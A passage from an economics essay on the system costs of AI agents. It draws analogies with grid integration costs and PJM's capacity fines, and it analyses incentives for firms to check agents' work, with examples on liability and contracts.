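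Conventional plants impose other costs on the rest of the grid. One coal plant followed the operator's signals so poorly that the grid needed 31 MW of extra fast-adjusting capacity. At one utility, a single customer accounted for 53% of the need for such capacity. Milligan and colleagues conclude that either everyone should pay for the costs they cause or nobody should, and that charging only wind and solar is unreasonable. Milligan, Ela and colleagues write in a related article, *Integration of Variable Generation, Cost-Causation, and Integration Costs*, that analysts should calculate integration costs "carefully, if at all".

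The size of the disputed part can depend on the point of view. *The Integration Costs of Wind and Solar Power* (Fürstenwerth, Pescia and Litz, 2015), a report for the German think tank Agora Energiewende, found little disagreement about grid and balancing costs, which it put at €5 to €13 per MWh for onshore wind and solar. But the effect on other power plants ranged from a cost of €13 to a benefit of €6 per MWh for the same German grid with half its power from wind and solar, depending largely on the price of carbon emissions. A power company also counts the lost value of plants it has already built, which its customers may not care about.

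Fürstenwerth and colleagues recommend avoiding the dispute over shared costs by comparing the total costs of different grids that are equally reliable. The table for the office likewise compares the total costs of two ways of finishing 100 tasks a day to the same standard. How the firm divides the shared costs doesn't change either total, although it matters if the firm wants to charge each department for its agents.

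Comparing totals still means deciding how to count what the firm has already paid for or can't get rid of. The same problem arose in the latest edition of *GenCost*, an annual report from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. That edition introduced a system cost, averaged over a mix of plants and storage that can meet all of a grid's needs. For the office, the equivalent is $2,280 ÷ 100, or $22.80 a task. *GenCost 2025-26* (Graham, Hayward and Foster, 2026) kept the measure for 2050 but dropped it for 2030, because existing plants dominate the near-term result and there is no consistent rule for counting the costs their owners have yet to recover. The Centre for Independent Studies' *Submission to Draft 2025-26 GenCost* had argued that the draft was wrong to ignore the existing system.

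If the office can't release any of its existing staff for a year, agents add $100 a day to its costs that year and save nothing unless those people find other useful work. The $1,720 saving appears only after the office has adjusted its staffing, and severance pay would reduce it. Similarly, Ueckerdt and colleagues expect the integration cost of wind to start higher and fall as the grid adapts.

### A fair comparison with people

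The example has so far assumed that the office's 10 people make no mistakes, take no sick days and need no manager, which biases the comparison against the agents. Hirth and colleagues argue that every kind of power plant has system costs and that wind differs from coal only in degree. The comparison between people and agents should likewise include the same cost terms for both.

| Assumption | Staff without agents | Cost | Staff with agents | Cost | Ratio |
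|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | $4,000 | 5.45 | $2,280 | 1.75 |
| Whole people only | 10 | $4,000 | 6 | $2,500 | 1.60 |
| Whole people, each absent on 5% of days | 13 | $5,200 | 7 | $2,900 | 1.79 |
| People's work also needs checks, and 5% is redone | 13 | $5,200 | 6.56 | $2,724 | 1.91 |
| Supervision adds 10% to the cost of each person | 10 | $4,400 | 5.45 | $2,498 | 1.76 |

When the office must employ a whole number of people, sick leave raises the daily saving from $1,500 to $2,300. The ratio rises only from 1.60 to 1.79, because the people who support the agents fall ill too. Sick leave makes more difference if all the agents fail together. The office would then need 11 people with agents and 13 without, so agents would save it $700 a day. With perfect attendance, it would lose $100 a day by using them.

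Supervision barely changes the ratio because its cost rises with the number of people, with or without agents. Checking people's work has a larger effect because an all-human office does it for every task, while an office with agents does it mostly for work done by hand during outages.

Human errors also change what the firm should charge for escaped errors. The relevant amount is

Extra loss = N × (e₁ − e₀) × L

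where e₁ is the share of errors that escape with agents and e₀ is the share that escape without them. If the agents' work has 3 errors per hundred tasks after checking and people's work has 2, the agents are responsible for one extra error a day, not three. If people's work has 4, using agents reduces the loss. L could also differ between the two, since people and agents make different mistakes. To measure e₀, the firm has to check its people's work as carefully as the agents', which few have had reason to do.

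Accounting for human fallibility therefore adds missing terms to the human side of the comparison. How often people make mistakes or miss work becomes an input, like the agents' failure rate.

### Better agents and extra work

Rapid improvement in models changes only the inputs to this calculation. If a new model cut the reject rate to 2% and the time for a check to 10%, the office would need 3.84 people and pay $1,636 a day. Using only people would then cost 2.4 times as much as using agents. If each group were also down only 1% of the time, the office would need 2.08 people, and using only people would cost 4.3 times as much. But a firm that has to cover an outage that stops every agent would still need all 10 people, however accurate its agents are.

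Improving an agent can also add to the fixed costs. Chatrath and colleagues say a firm should rerun the whole test when it materially changes its agent or model. They also require fresh cases if the firm changes an oversight rule after seeing the test results. If experts must determine the right answers to 375 new cases at $40 each, the test costs $15,000. Repeating it every three months would cost about $240 a working day, more than twice what the office spends on computing.

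Agents can also do work that nobody was paid to do before. Suppose the office could answer 100 more requests a day, each worth $15 to the firm. It would never pay a person $40 to answer one. Agents could attempt them all for $1 each, and a reviewer could check each answer for $10. If the office drops the 10 answers that fail, it pays $1,100 for 90 usable ones worth $1,350 and gains $250 a day. It also needs no fallback staff for these requests, because nobody was relying on the answers.

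A comparison of costs alone would show this as $1,100 of extra spending, so the sum must also include the value of the additional output. Some power studies make a similar correction. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of powering data centres to the same reliability. Solar power and batteries wired for direct current were rarely the cheapest per unit of electricity. When the comparison included the value of computing lost while waiting for power, they became the cheapest in 85% of US locations, because they could start sooner. The share fell to 55% if gas plants could be built faster.

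Value is harder to measure than cost and easy to overstate. A firm knows what it used to pay people for a task, but it can only estimate what an extra report or answer is worth. If it calculates old and new work separately, a guess about the value of the new work can't hide a loss on the old.

### Where the comparison with electricity fails

A grid planner can treat the wind as given, but a firm's choices about agents can change the inputs to its system cost. Relying on agents can make fallback more expensive, because people lose skill. If work by hand took the staff 25% longer, the office would need 6.4 people instead of 5.45, and its cost would rise from $2,280 to $2,650. The firm can also change the reject rate by giving agents clearer instructions or easier tasks.

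Losses from agent errors are also harder to average than losses from grid shortfalls. The harm a shortfall does to each customer depends largely on how long the power is off, but an agent's error on a $40 task can cost almost nothing or far more than the task was worth. Suppose one error escapes each working day and one such error in 10,000 costs $1 million. That adds an average of $100 a day to the system cost, as much as all the computing. But the firm has only about a 2.5% chance of seeing a $1 million error in a given year, so it would probably estimate this cost as zero from its records. A firm facing this kind of risk needs a separate limit on severe errors, which READY allows, or a human check on every task where one could happen.

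## When firms gain by spending too little on oversight

The calculations so far count all the harm from agents' errors as a cost to the firm. In practice, customers, suppliers and strangers bear some of it. A firm that minimises only its own costs ignores their losses, so it may check its agents' work less than would minimise the total cost to everyone.

### Private and social thresholds

Suppose a check costs c and catches a share d of errors. Errors occur with probability p and cause harm L on average, and the firm bears a share s of that harm. (Here s no longer means the share of outputs a firm samples.) A check then prevents p × d × L of harm on average, so it is worth its cost to society if

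c < p × d × L

but to the firm only if

c < s × p × d × L

If the cost falls between these two limits, the firm saves money by skipping a check that prevents more harm than it costs.

Suppose an AI agent makes errors on 5% of tasks, each error causes an average of $1,000 in harm, and a $10 check catches 80% of errors. The check prevents an average of $40 of harm per task, so a firm that bears less than a quarter of the harm won't pay for it. If the firm bears 10%, skipping the check saves it $10 and adds $4 to its losses, so it gains $6 per task while other people lose $36. Over 25,000 tasks a year, the firm gains $150,000 and other people lose $900,000.

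These formulas leave out the cost of correcting the errors that a check finds. The firm pays that cost in full, even when someone else would have suffered the harm, so it will check only if c < p × d × (s × L − H), where H is the cost of redoing the task. If H is $40, the firm has to bear at least 29% of the harm before it will check.

At an error rate of 1%, the same check prevents only $8 of harm, so checking every task isn't worthwhile even to society. Rare but very large harms can reverse this. If one error in 1,000 causes an extra $1 million of harm, the average harm per error doubles to $2,000 and the check prevents $16. The check would then be worthwhile to society, but the firm would pay for it only if it bore more than 62.5% of the harm.

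A more accurate agent can therefore cause more harm than a less accurate one. The table shows results for a firm that bears 40% of the harm, again excluding the cost of redoing work.

| Error rate | Harm a check prevents | Firm's share of that | Does the firm check? | Remaining harm per task | Harm plus checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 | $16.00 | Yes | $10 | $20 |
| 2.5% | $20 | $8.00 | No | $25 | $25 |
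| 1% | $8 | $3.20 | No | $10 | $10 |

When the error rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, the firm stops checking and the remaining harm rises from $10 to $25 a task. The harm returns to $10 only when the error rate reaches 1%.

### What lowers the firm's share

The simplest cause is that the harm falls on people outside the firm. An agent that emails personal data to the wrong address harms the person the data is about, who may not be a customer. When a stopped Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance in San Francisco, the patient had to wait longer.

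A firm that is legally liable for all the harm its errors cause may still bear only part of the cost, because some harm is never traced to the error and some is compensated late. Wrong work that looks plausible is especially hard to trace. Suppose half of the harm is traced to the firm, and the firm pays full compensation for that half five years after the harm, without interest. At a discount rate of 10%, a payment due in five years costs the firm 62% of its face value today, so the firm bears 0.5 × 0.62, or 31%, of the total cost.

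A firm also can't lose more than it owns. Suppose errors cost $1,000 on average because one in 1,000 costs $1 million and the rest are harmless. A firm with $200,000 in assets bears at most 20% of the harm from a serious error. The first one would bankrupt it, but until then its costs are lower without checks.

Even when a firm bears all the harm itself, its managers can create the same gap. The cost of checking appears in this year's budget, while the losses may appear later or in another department. A manager whose pay reflects all the savings but only a tenth of the losses will act like a firm that bears 10% of the harm. In the first example, the firm then loses $30 on every unchecked task. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes a related risk, that firms will favour agents that do well on visible measures such as speed or volume without proper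 human checks.

### Cost curves for automating and verifying

That article summarises *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which builds a model of the whole economy around the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check. It ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. For the task at position i,

Cost to automate = i ÷ K

Cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge, w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. Firms automate a task if automation costs less than the human wage. They verify the result only if verification costs less than B, the most they are willing to pay for safety. These two conditions divide all work into four zones.

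| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

As computing (K) grows, more tasks become cheap to automate, but the extra computing does not change the cost of human verification. Tasks that were too expensive to verify therefore move into the Runaway Risk Zone. In the model, people gain experience by doing the work that agents take over. If they lose half their experience and nothing else changes, verification costs twice as much.

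To show why a firm might knowingly deploy unverified work, the paper has it choose the verification budget that minimises

Spending on verification + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − v) × A

where A is the amount of work agents do and v is the share that people verify. The term τ measures how closely the agents' work matches what people intended, from 0 to 1, and ℓ is what the firm pays for each unit of unverified work that misses the mark. So 1 − τ does roughly the job of the error rate in the simpler formula, and ℓ does the job of the harm the firm bears. If ℓ is zero, the firm spends as little as it can on verification. Its best budget rises with ℓ and with the amount of work, and falls as τ improves, which is the pattern in the table above. The paper therefore expects firms to hire expert checkers where failure is expensive for them, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and to do without them where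 harm is diffuse.

The amount of unverified work that goes wrong can grow faster than the total amount of work. Suppose agents do 1,000 units of work, people verify 600, and τ is 0.9. Then 0.1 × 400, or 40 units, go wrong unnoticed. If the agents' work doubles but people can still verify only 600 units, the number rises to 0.1 × 1,400, or 140.

Firms may also check too little because other firms share the benefits. The paper argues that one firm's verification produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that others can use. Suppose 100 firms run the same model, and finding a serious fault in it would cost $50,000 and save each of them $2,000. Together they would save $200,000, but no single firm would spend $50,000 to save $2,000.

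Several of these results depend heavily on assumptions. The claim that slow feedback makes verification unaffordable comes from multiplying the expert's wage by the whole waiting time, on the grounds that the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known. But if a review takes an hour and the outcome takes a year, a firm normally pays for the hour. For long projects, the formula is closer to the cost of guaranteeing the work than to the cost of checking it.

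The treatment of experience is inconsistent too. In the core model, wages stay fixed, so losing experience makes checks more expensive. An extension assumes that wages rise faster than experience. If wages are proportional to experience to the power 1.5, an expert with four times the experience earns eight times as much and needs a quarter of the time, so each check costs twice as much. Losing experience would then make checks cheaper. A scarcity of experts could raise their wages at every level of experience, but the formula doesn't include that effect.

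The paper has no data on how firms behave, and some of its historical examples fit its argument about incentives poorly. One is Zillow's home-buying business, which closed in 2021 after its pricing model systematically overvalued houses. Zillow owned those houses, so it had every reason to check the prices, and it still failed. Making firms bear more of the harm would not have prevented this failure.

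### When the worker decides how much to check

Even a firm that wants careful checks usually relies on employees to make them. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who can do a task by hand or delegate it to AI, and who then chooses how much effort to spend checking the result. If the employee finds an error, they redo the task. The chance that a delegated task ends well is

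Chance of success = a + (1 − a) × f × b

where a is the AI's success rate, b is the worker's own, and f is the share of the AI's errors that the worker catches. More effort raises f, but each extra bit of effort adds less.

In the paper's main example, success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution. The worker bears the full cost of the effort, while the institution bears 30% of it, for example through higher pay. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%.

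The next table applies these values to a worker who catches only 23% of errors with full effort. Doing the task by hand takes this worker 2.5 units of effort, and a full check takes 1. The gains are relative to working by hand.

| Worker's choice | Chance of success | Gain to the worker | Gain to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task by hand | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Delegate without checking | 65% | 1.10 | −1.85 |
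| Delegate and check fully | 71% | 0.75 | −0.64 |

The worker does best by delegating without checking, which is the worst of the three options for the institution. A better checker, who could catch 55% of errors with full effort, would choose about 70% of full effort and catch 45%. The chance of success would rise to 77%, and the institution would gain 0.92 over work by hand. AI can thus raise the value of one employee's work and lower another's, even when both respond sensibly to their incentives.

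Huang and colleagues also find that a better AI system can reduce the quality of the work. For example, a fast worker might spend only 1 unit of effort doing the task by hand and be very poor at checking the AI's work. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, delegating would save the worker 1 unit of effort but lose them 1.4 through worse outcomes, so they keep working by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, that loss falls to 0.7 and the worker delegates everything without checking. The success rate then drops from 75% to 70%, and the institution loses 1.0.

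The switch is abrupt because the worker's gain is linear in the amount delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the square of the amount delegated, workers switch more gradually, but some still check too little. The loss of quality depends instead on the assumption that the worker and the institution want different things. If their stakes and costs were the same and workers judged the AI's accuracy correctly, access to AI could not make the institution worse off. Workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy do less checking.

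An employer that can observe effort could pay for checking directly. Huang and colleagues test a reward of 0.2 units for full effort, and proportionally less for partial effort, and find that more workers check. But the reward would raise the effort of the poor checker in the table from zero to only about 8% of the maximum, so that worker needs training more than a small bonus.

The numbers in the example are illustrative, chosen to make the effects visible, so they can't show how common the problem is.

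### Evidence of skipped and nominal checks

Neither paper measures how often firms or workers skip checks. Huang and colleagues do show how real data could be used in their model, with a set of chest X-ray readings by 33 clinicians. They work through one clinician's results on 38 cases, counting a case as correct only if the reading matched the experts' on all 14 conditions.

| Who read the X-rays | Correct cases | Share correct |
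|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 17 | 44.7% |
| AI alone | 14 | 36.8% |
| Clinician with AI | 15 | 39.5% |

With AI, the clinician took 32% less time and was slightly less accurate. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, despite spending nearly all of the remaining time on checking. This would be a nominal check, which takes time but catches little. But the 9% figure depends on a single extra correct case and assumes that the clinician first handed the whole task to the AI. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to connect data to the model, not as a test of the model.

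Surveys offer some indirect evidence. In one survey described earlier, employees who received low-quality AI work spent nearly two hours dealing with each instance. At the clerk's $39 an hour, that costs the recipient's employer about $78. A ten-minute check by the sender costs $6.50, so it pays for itself within a company if it prevents one such case in every 12 checks. But a sender who doesn't bear the cost of those two hours has no financial reason to check. The survey can't show whether senders skipped the check or made it and missed the problem. In another survey, most daily users said they check AI work as carefully as they check people's work.

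Anthropic's test of dangerous commands measures nominal approval more directly. The testers bore none of the harm, so their low refusal rate fits the theory, but approval fatigue could explain some of it, and the test did not vary the stakes.

A firm could look in its own records for checks that were done in name only. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word report takes 20 minutes to read, so an approval after one minute can't reflect a full reading. The firm can identify many careless checks this way, though a long review time doesn't prove that a check was careful.

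### Missing money in electricity

Power markets have a similar problem with plants that run only when supply is short. These plants must recover a year's costs in a few hours, and rules often limit what they can charge then.

Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft (2013), in *Capacity Market Fundamentals*, give an example in which a megawatt of reliable capacity costs $80,000 a year and customers would pay $20,000 per megawatt-hour to avoid a blackout. If blackouts last five hours a year, another megawatt prevents $100,000 of losses and is worth building. At four hours the benefit equals the cost, so building should stop there:

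Best hours of blackout a year = yearly cost of capacity ÷ value of lost power

If plants earned $20,000 per megawatt-hour during blackouts, investors would build until blackouts fell to the ideal four hours a year. With a price cap of $1,000, a plant that earned money only during blackouts would need 80 hours of them a year to cover its costs. At four hours, it would earn $4,000 per megawatt of capacity and fall $76,000 short, a gap economists call "missing money". The cap lets the plant collect only 5% of the value it provides. This has the same effect as letting a firm bear only 5% of the harm it causes, because in both cases the party that pays for protection receives too little of the benefit.

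Joskow and Tirole (2007), in *Reliability and competitive electricity markets*, show that a price cap below the competitive peak price leads to a long-run shortage of plants for peak hours. Regulators can make up the plants' lost revenue by requiring electricity suppliers to pay for capacity in advance. This works fully only in simple cases. If market power distorts prices at more than two levels of demand, one cap and one capacity payment can't correct all of those prices.

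Economists disagree about the underlying cause. Cramton and Stoft (2006), in *The Convergence of Market Designs for Adequate Generating Capacity*, trace the problem to missing money. The later paper by Cramton and colleagues traces it further back, to customers who can't see or respond to changing prices. During a blackout, demand exceeds supply at any price, so no market price exists and someone would have to set one even if the cap were removed. Moye and Meyn, in *The Use of Marginal Energy Costs*, blame a misapplication of marginal cost theory rather than market design or regulators.

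The customer-based explanation carries over best to agents, because people who buy an agent's work usually can't see how carefully the seller checked it. Suppose one supplier charges $30 for checked reports and another $20 for unchecked ones that look the same. Buyers will choose the cheaper report, and the careful supplier will lose business or stop checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts this kind of market for agents' work.

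### Reserves as a shared good

Price caps are one reason power companies might hold too little in reserve, and the risk of network collapse is another. Joskow and Tirole distinguish an orderly blackout, in which the operator cuts off some customers to match the available supply, from a collapse of the whole network. A working plant is extremely valuable in an orderly blackout, and its owner can profit from having built it, but the plant is almost worthless in a collapse because it can't deliver its power.

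The August 2003 blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in the eastern United States and Ontario. Over 60,000 MW of generating capacity stopped within minutes, including most of New York's. New York had more than enough plants to meet its own demand, but a company's own reserves could not protect it from a failure that started elsewhere.

In Joskow and Tirole's model, the operator schedules extra capacity equal to a share r of demand before it knows which plants will fail. The network survives if

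Share of plants that work × (1 + r) ≥ 1

A network with a 12% reserve can lose up to 10.7% of its scheduled capacity and still meet demand. But each user is too small to change the network's reliability, so nobody would pay for reserves voluntarily, and without them the network would fail whenever something broke. Operators therefore buy reserves for everyone or require suppliers to buy them. They schedule extra capacity equal to roughly 10 to 12% of demand for reserves and other support services.

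### Counting on the same emergency staff

Firms that use agents could create a similar shortage if they all plan to hire the same people in an emergency. The support desk in the earlier example needs 14 extra people when its agents stop. Suppose 20 such firms share an agency that supplies trained temporary staff, and that each firm's agents are down 5% of the time.

If the outages are independent, three or fewer firms need help at once 98.4% of the time, so 42 people are usually enough. They are busy about a third of the time, so if each costs the agency $39 an hour, it has to charge about $119 per hour worked.

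If all 20 firms use the same AI provider, they need 280 people at once, and the agency's 42 can fill only 15% of the posts. The staff would work 5% of the time, so the agency would have to charge $780 an hour to break even. At $119, it would recover only 15% of its costs. It would then close or train fewer people, while each firm's fallback plan would still look sound. This is the same missing-money problem as before, except that an ordinary hourly rate, rather than a price cap, keeps revenue too low.

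Whether emergency staff are also a shared good depends on what happens when a firm fails. If one support desk stops answering, a competitor with its own fallback staff can keep working and may gain customers. This resembles an orderly blackout, and firms have good reason to keep their own staff. Joskow and Tirole's argument about collapse applies when one firm's failure stops others from working. If a payments company can't process transactions, thousands of fully staffed shops may be unable to sell anything, and hiring more people won't help them. The payments company's fallback staff protect the shops too, and it will probably employ too few unless the shops pay for them.

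### Firms that check too much

Incentives can also lead firms to spend too much. Cramton and colleagues warn that a price cap on electricity can be too high. In one of their examples, lost power is worth $10,000 per megawatt-hour to most customers, but a few unusual customers push the price to $20,000, so investors build too many plants.

Fear of blame can have the same effect on checking. A manager may face criticism for one error that escapes, while nobody notices the cost of 1,000 unnecessary checks. Suppose a manager treats every escaped error as five times as bad as it is. At an error rate of 1%, the $10 check prevents $8 of harm but appears to the manager to prevent $40. The manager checks everything and wastes $2 a task, or $50,000 a year in the office with 25,000 tasks.

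A rule that requires a check on every task can be more wasteful, because it may stay in force after the agents improve. At an error rate of 0.1%, each check prevents $0.80 of harm on average, so even the fearful manager would stop checking. Under the rule, the office would still spend $250,000 a year to prevent $20,000 of harm.

An institution may also demand too much checking when its employees bear most of the effort. In Huang and colleagues' main example, the institution bears only 30% of the cost of a check. Consider a worker who takes 2.5 units of effort to do the task by hand and can catch only 9% of the AI's errors. The institution would want a full check, because it would gain about 0.60, twice its share of the cost. But the worker would gain only about 0.25 and spend 1 unit of effort, which is more than their combined gain of about 0.85.

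An unnecessary check directly wastes no more than its price, but the harm from skipping a check can exceed that amount without limit. This favours checking when the error rate is uncertain, although unnecessary checks also delay work, lead reviewers to reject good outputs and use up their attention. A firm can therefore spend heavily on checks and still miss serious errors. The office spends $250,000 on quick checks of every task. The same money would buy about 2,900 reviews at $86 each, OpenAI's estimate for GDPval, which is enough to cover the riskiest 12% of the office's work.

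## Rules and contracts that charge for unreliability

Firms spend too little on oversight when other people bear the losses, so one remedy is to charge them for those losses. Power markets have long done this by paying suppliers for capacity according to its measured reliability and fining those who fail to deliver in an emergency. The hardest test of the grid operator PJM's fines came in December 2022, when a winter storm knocked out almost a quarter of its generating capacity.

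### How PJM pays for capacity and fines failure

PJM buys capacity in an auction, normally about three years ahead, and pays for each plant's rated capacity rather than its full size. The price in the July 2026 auction was $325 per megawatt per day, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). At that price, a 100 MW gas plant rated at 75% would earn $8.9 million a year, and a 100 MW wind farm rated at 37% would earn $4.4 million.

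In return, suppliers must deliver when PJM declares an emergency. PJM introduced its present fines after a cold spell in 2014, when unexpectedly many plants failed. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US power markets, explains the formula in FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2024):

Fine per megawatt for each five minutes = net cost of new entry ÷ 360

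The net cost of new entry is what a new plant would need from the capacity market each year on top of what it earns by selling power. PJM estimates 30 hours of emergencies a year, or 360 five-minute intervals. If the net cost is $90,000 per megawatt, the fine is $250 per megawatt for each interval, or $3,000 an hour. A plant that failed for all 30 hours would pay $90,000 per megawatt, roughly the cost of replacing its capacity for the year.

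PJM multiplies each plant's commitment by a ratio that reflects how much of the fleet PJM needed at the time. If the ratio is 80%, a plant that committed 100 MW must deliver 80 MW. If it delivers 50 MW, it pays for the missing 30 MW, or $90,000 an hour in this example. The money goes to suppliers that delivered more than they owed.

### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott hit PJM's region on 23 and 24 December 2022. At the worst point, 24% of PJM's capacity was unexpectedly offline, and gas plants made up about 70% of the unplanned outages, as Utility Dive reported from PJM's review. PJM avoided blackouts and exported power to neighbours that did not. It fined about 750 suppliers a total of $1.8 billion, or 83% of what they earned from capacity that year.

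PJM (2023) observed that much of the power plant fleet failed "despite high penalties", because of equipment failures, freezing and a lack of gas. In Maryland Matters' *The nation’s biggest electric capacity market needs fixing, critics say*, an expert at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, put the penalties at about $100,000 for each megawatt a plant didn't deliver, and said this was too little to make owners pay for protection against the cold.

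Over time, PJM's fines may average less than the cost of weatherproofing a plant. A plant pays only for its shortfall, and the fined suppliers as a group kept 17% of their capacity pay in the year of Winter Storm Elliott, even though a megawatt of capacity earned only $18,250 that year at PJM's main auction price. Emergencies are also rare. If a storm like Elliott came every eight years, a fine of 83% of one year's pay would average about 10% of pay a year.

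Suppliers filed 15 complaints. According to FERC's *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement* (2023), they argued that PJM had misjudged demand, declared emergencies without following the proper procedure, and fined plants it never called on. The settlement cut the fines by 31.7%. PJM (2024) puts the final total at about $1.25 billion, so the fined suppliers kept roughly $950 million of the nearly $2.2 billion they had earned.

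Because fines pay for bonuses, the bonuses for suppliers that had delivered extra power fell by the same percentage. Utility Dive reported that Constellation, which was due a large bonus, had opposed settlement talks but supported the settlement because it reduced uncertainty. PJM had sought the talks partly to avoid defaults and bankruptcies. Fines that suppliers can't pay are hard to enforce in full, and the settlement reduced these fines after the event.

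PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, objected to the whole approach. Its *Comments on PJM's CIFP Proposals* (2023) called the fines extremely high, infrequent and hard to predict. PJM had fined solar farms for not producing power at night, because it treated their reduced rating as a promise of steady output. The fines also raised the price of capacity. Suppliers may include the risk of fines in their offers, and after Elliott the most a poorly performing plant could justify adding rose from less than $10 per megawatt-day to about $50. Customers can therefore end up paying for part of the risk meant to discipline suppliers.

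### What PJM changed

In July 2023, FERC approved a narrower definition of an emergency, so that fines would apply less often. In January 2024, it approved two larger changes. PJM extended marginal capacity credit to gas, coal and nuclear plants. It had previously rated these plants by how often they broke down, without accounting for plants failing at the same time. PJM also limited a plant's yearly fines to 150% of its capacity revenue.

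The old limit on penalties was 1.5 times the net cost of new entry, regardless of what a plant was paid. The new limit depends on what the plant is paid. At $325 a day, it is about $178,000 per megawatt. At the 2024/25 price of $28.92, it would have been about $15,800. A plant that delivered nothing would have reached that lower limit in just over five hours, at $3,000 an hour. Constellation objected to this, and public-interest groups argued that lower limits weaken the incentive to perform. FERC replied that plants would still have an incentive to run after reaching the limit, because power prices are high in an emergency.

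A third change fixed a flaw in the formula. In some areas, new plants could expect to cover almost all their costs by selling power, so their net cost of new entry was close to zero, and so was the fine. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2025) approved a single rate for the whole region, which PJM has applied since the 2026/27 delivery year. The market monitor objected that plants don't need a high fine where power sales already cover their costs.

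Plants seem to have done better in Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. At peak demand, 12% of PJM's gas capacity, 18% of its coal and 7% of its wind were out of service, according to figures in Goggin (2026). The rules may not be the only reason, because PJM also scheduled plants in advance and conserved oil for the forecast peak (Romero Luna (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern*). The utility Monongahela Power contends that the early scheduling may have broken PJM's rules, and is seeking to recover $145 million (Howland (2026), in *PJM urges FERC to dismiss Mon Power ‘fishing expedition’*).

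Paying for dependable capacity has not produced enough of it. PJM's July 2026 auction committed $16.4 billion but left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. The amount bought rose by 3,733 MW, which PJM attributes mainly to higher ratings and to owners offering more of their existing capacity. New and upgraded plants supplied only 525 MW. The auction had a price cap, which PJM says can discourage investment.

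### Payment per completed task

Contracts and laws charge for agents' unreliability, but each covers only some of the costs. No single body buys agents' work on everyone's behalf the way PJM buys electricity capacity.

| Instrument | Cost it covers | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per completed task | Failed attempts | Vendor |
| Compensation for outages | Fallback staff | Vendor |
| Legal liability | Escaped errors | Usually the firm using the agent |
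| Insurance | Rare, large losses | Insurer |
| Oversight law | Checking | Developer and user |
| Continuity law | Fallback | Financial firms |
| Audits of developers | Testing and safety procedures | Developer |

A vendor that charges per completed task bears the cost of failed attempts. The software company Intercom launched its customer-service agent Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, so customers who give up can also count as resolved. If 60 of 100 conversations count as resolved but ten of those customers gave up, a business using Fin pays $59.40 for 50 real resolutions, or about $1.19 each. It also pays full price for a wrong answer that the customer believed.

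A contract could instead make the vendor compensate the buyer for wrong work, with the amount set high enough to account for errors the buyer never finds. If an error costs $1,000 and the buyer detects one in four, the vendor faces the full cost only if it pays $4,000 for each detected error. The buyer would still have to look for errors, and the two sides would need someone independent to settle disputes about what counts as one. Judging a report is harder than reading a meter, as PJM does, because professional reviewers often disagree about whether a report is good enough.

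### Compensation for outages

Cloud contracts commonly compensate customers for downtime with a credit against the bill. For the office with 100 tasks a day, even a full refund for a lost day would be only $100, while doing that day's work by hand would cost $4,000.

PJM's method would base the fine on the cost of replacement. To cover an outage of all its agents, the office needs 6.5 more people than it needs for checking and redoing work. These extra people cost $2,600 a day, or $650,000 over 250 working days. If the agents are down on 12.5 of those days, the equivalent fine is $52,000 per day of outage. The vendor earns only $25,000 a year from this customer, so it would refuse the contract or raise its price by about $650,000.

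Such a fine would pass the cost back to the office, as PJM's fines did to some extent with its customers. It helps only if the vendor can prevent outages more cheaply than the office can staff for them. If a backup provider would cut downtime from 5% of days to 1.5%, the vendor's expected fines would fall by $455,000 a year, and it would gain from arranging any backup that cost less than that. The vendor has an advantage over an office acting alone because one backup could serve many customers.

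### Legal liability

Liability makes a firm pay for errors that harm other people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

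The Moffatt ruling places the cost on the firm that deployed the system, which also decides how much to check its output. But few people will go to a tribunal over C$650. If one misled passenger in 50 did so, the airline would pay about C$13 in damages per error, so it would have little financial reason to prevent such errors. Moffatt also had a screenshot to prove the error, and plausible wrong advice is usually harder to trace.

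Later cases test whether vendors can be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells software for screening candidates, on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 the court let an age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software had discriminated. If vendors become liable, they will have more reason to test their systems, though employers might check less.

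The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence. The directive covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but excludes purely financial loss, so it would not have helped a passenger in Moffatt's position.

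*Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends liability rules that make firms pay for rare, very large losses as well as ordinary ones. Such rules work only if the firm can pay. FERC noted that the fines after Winter Storm Elliott showed that large penalties can bankrupt suppliers. A small AI vendor could also go bankrupt, leaving its customers with the losses.

### Insurance

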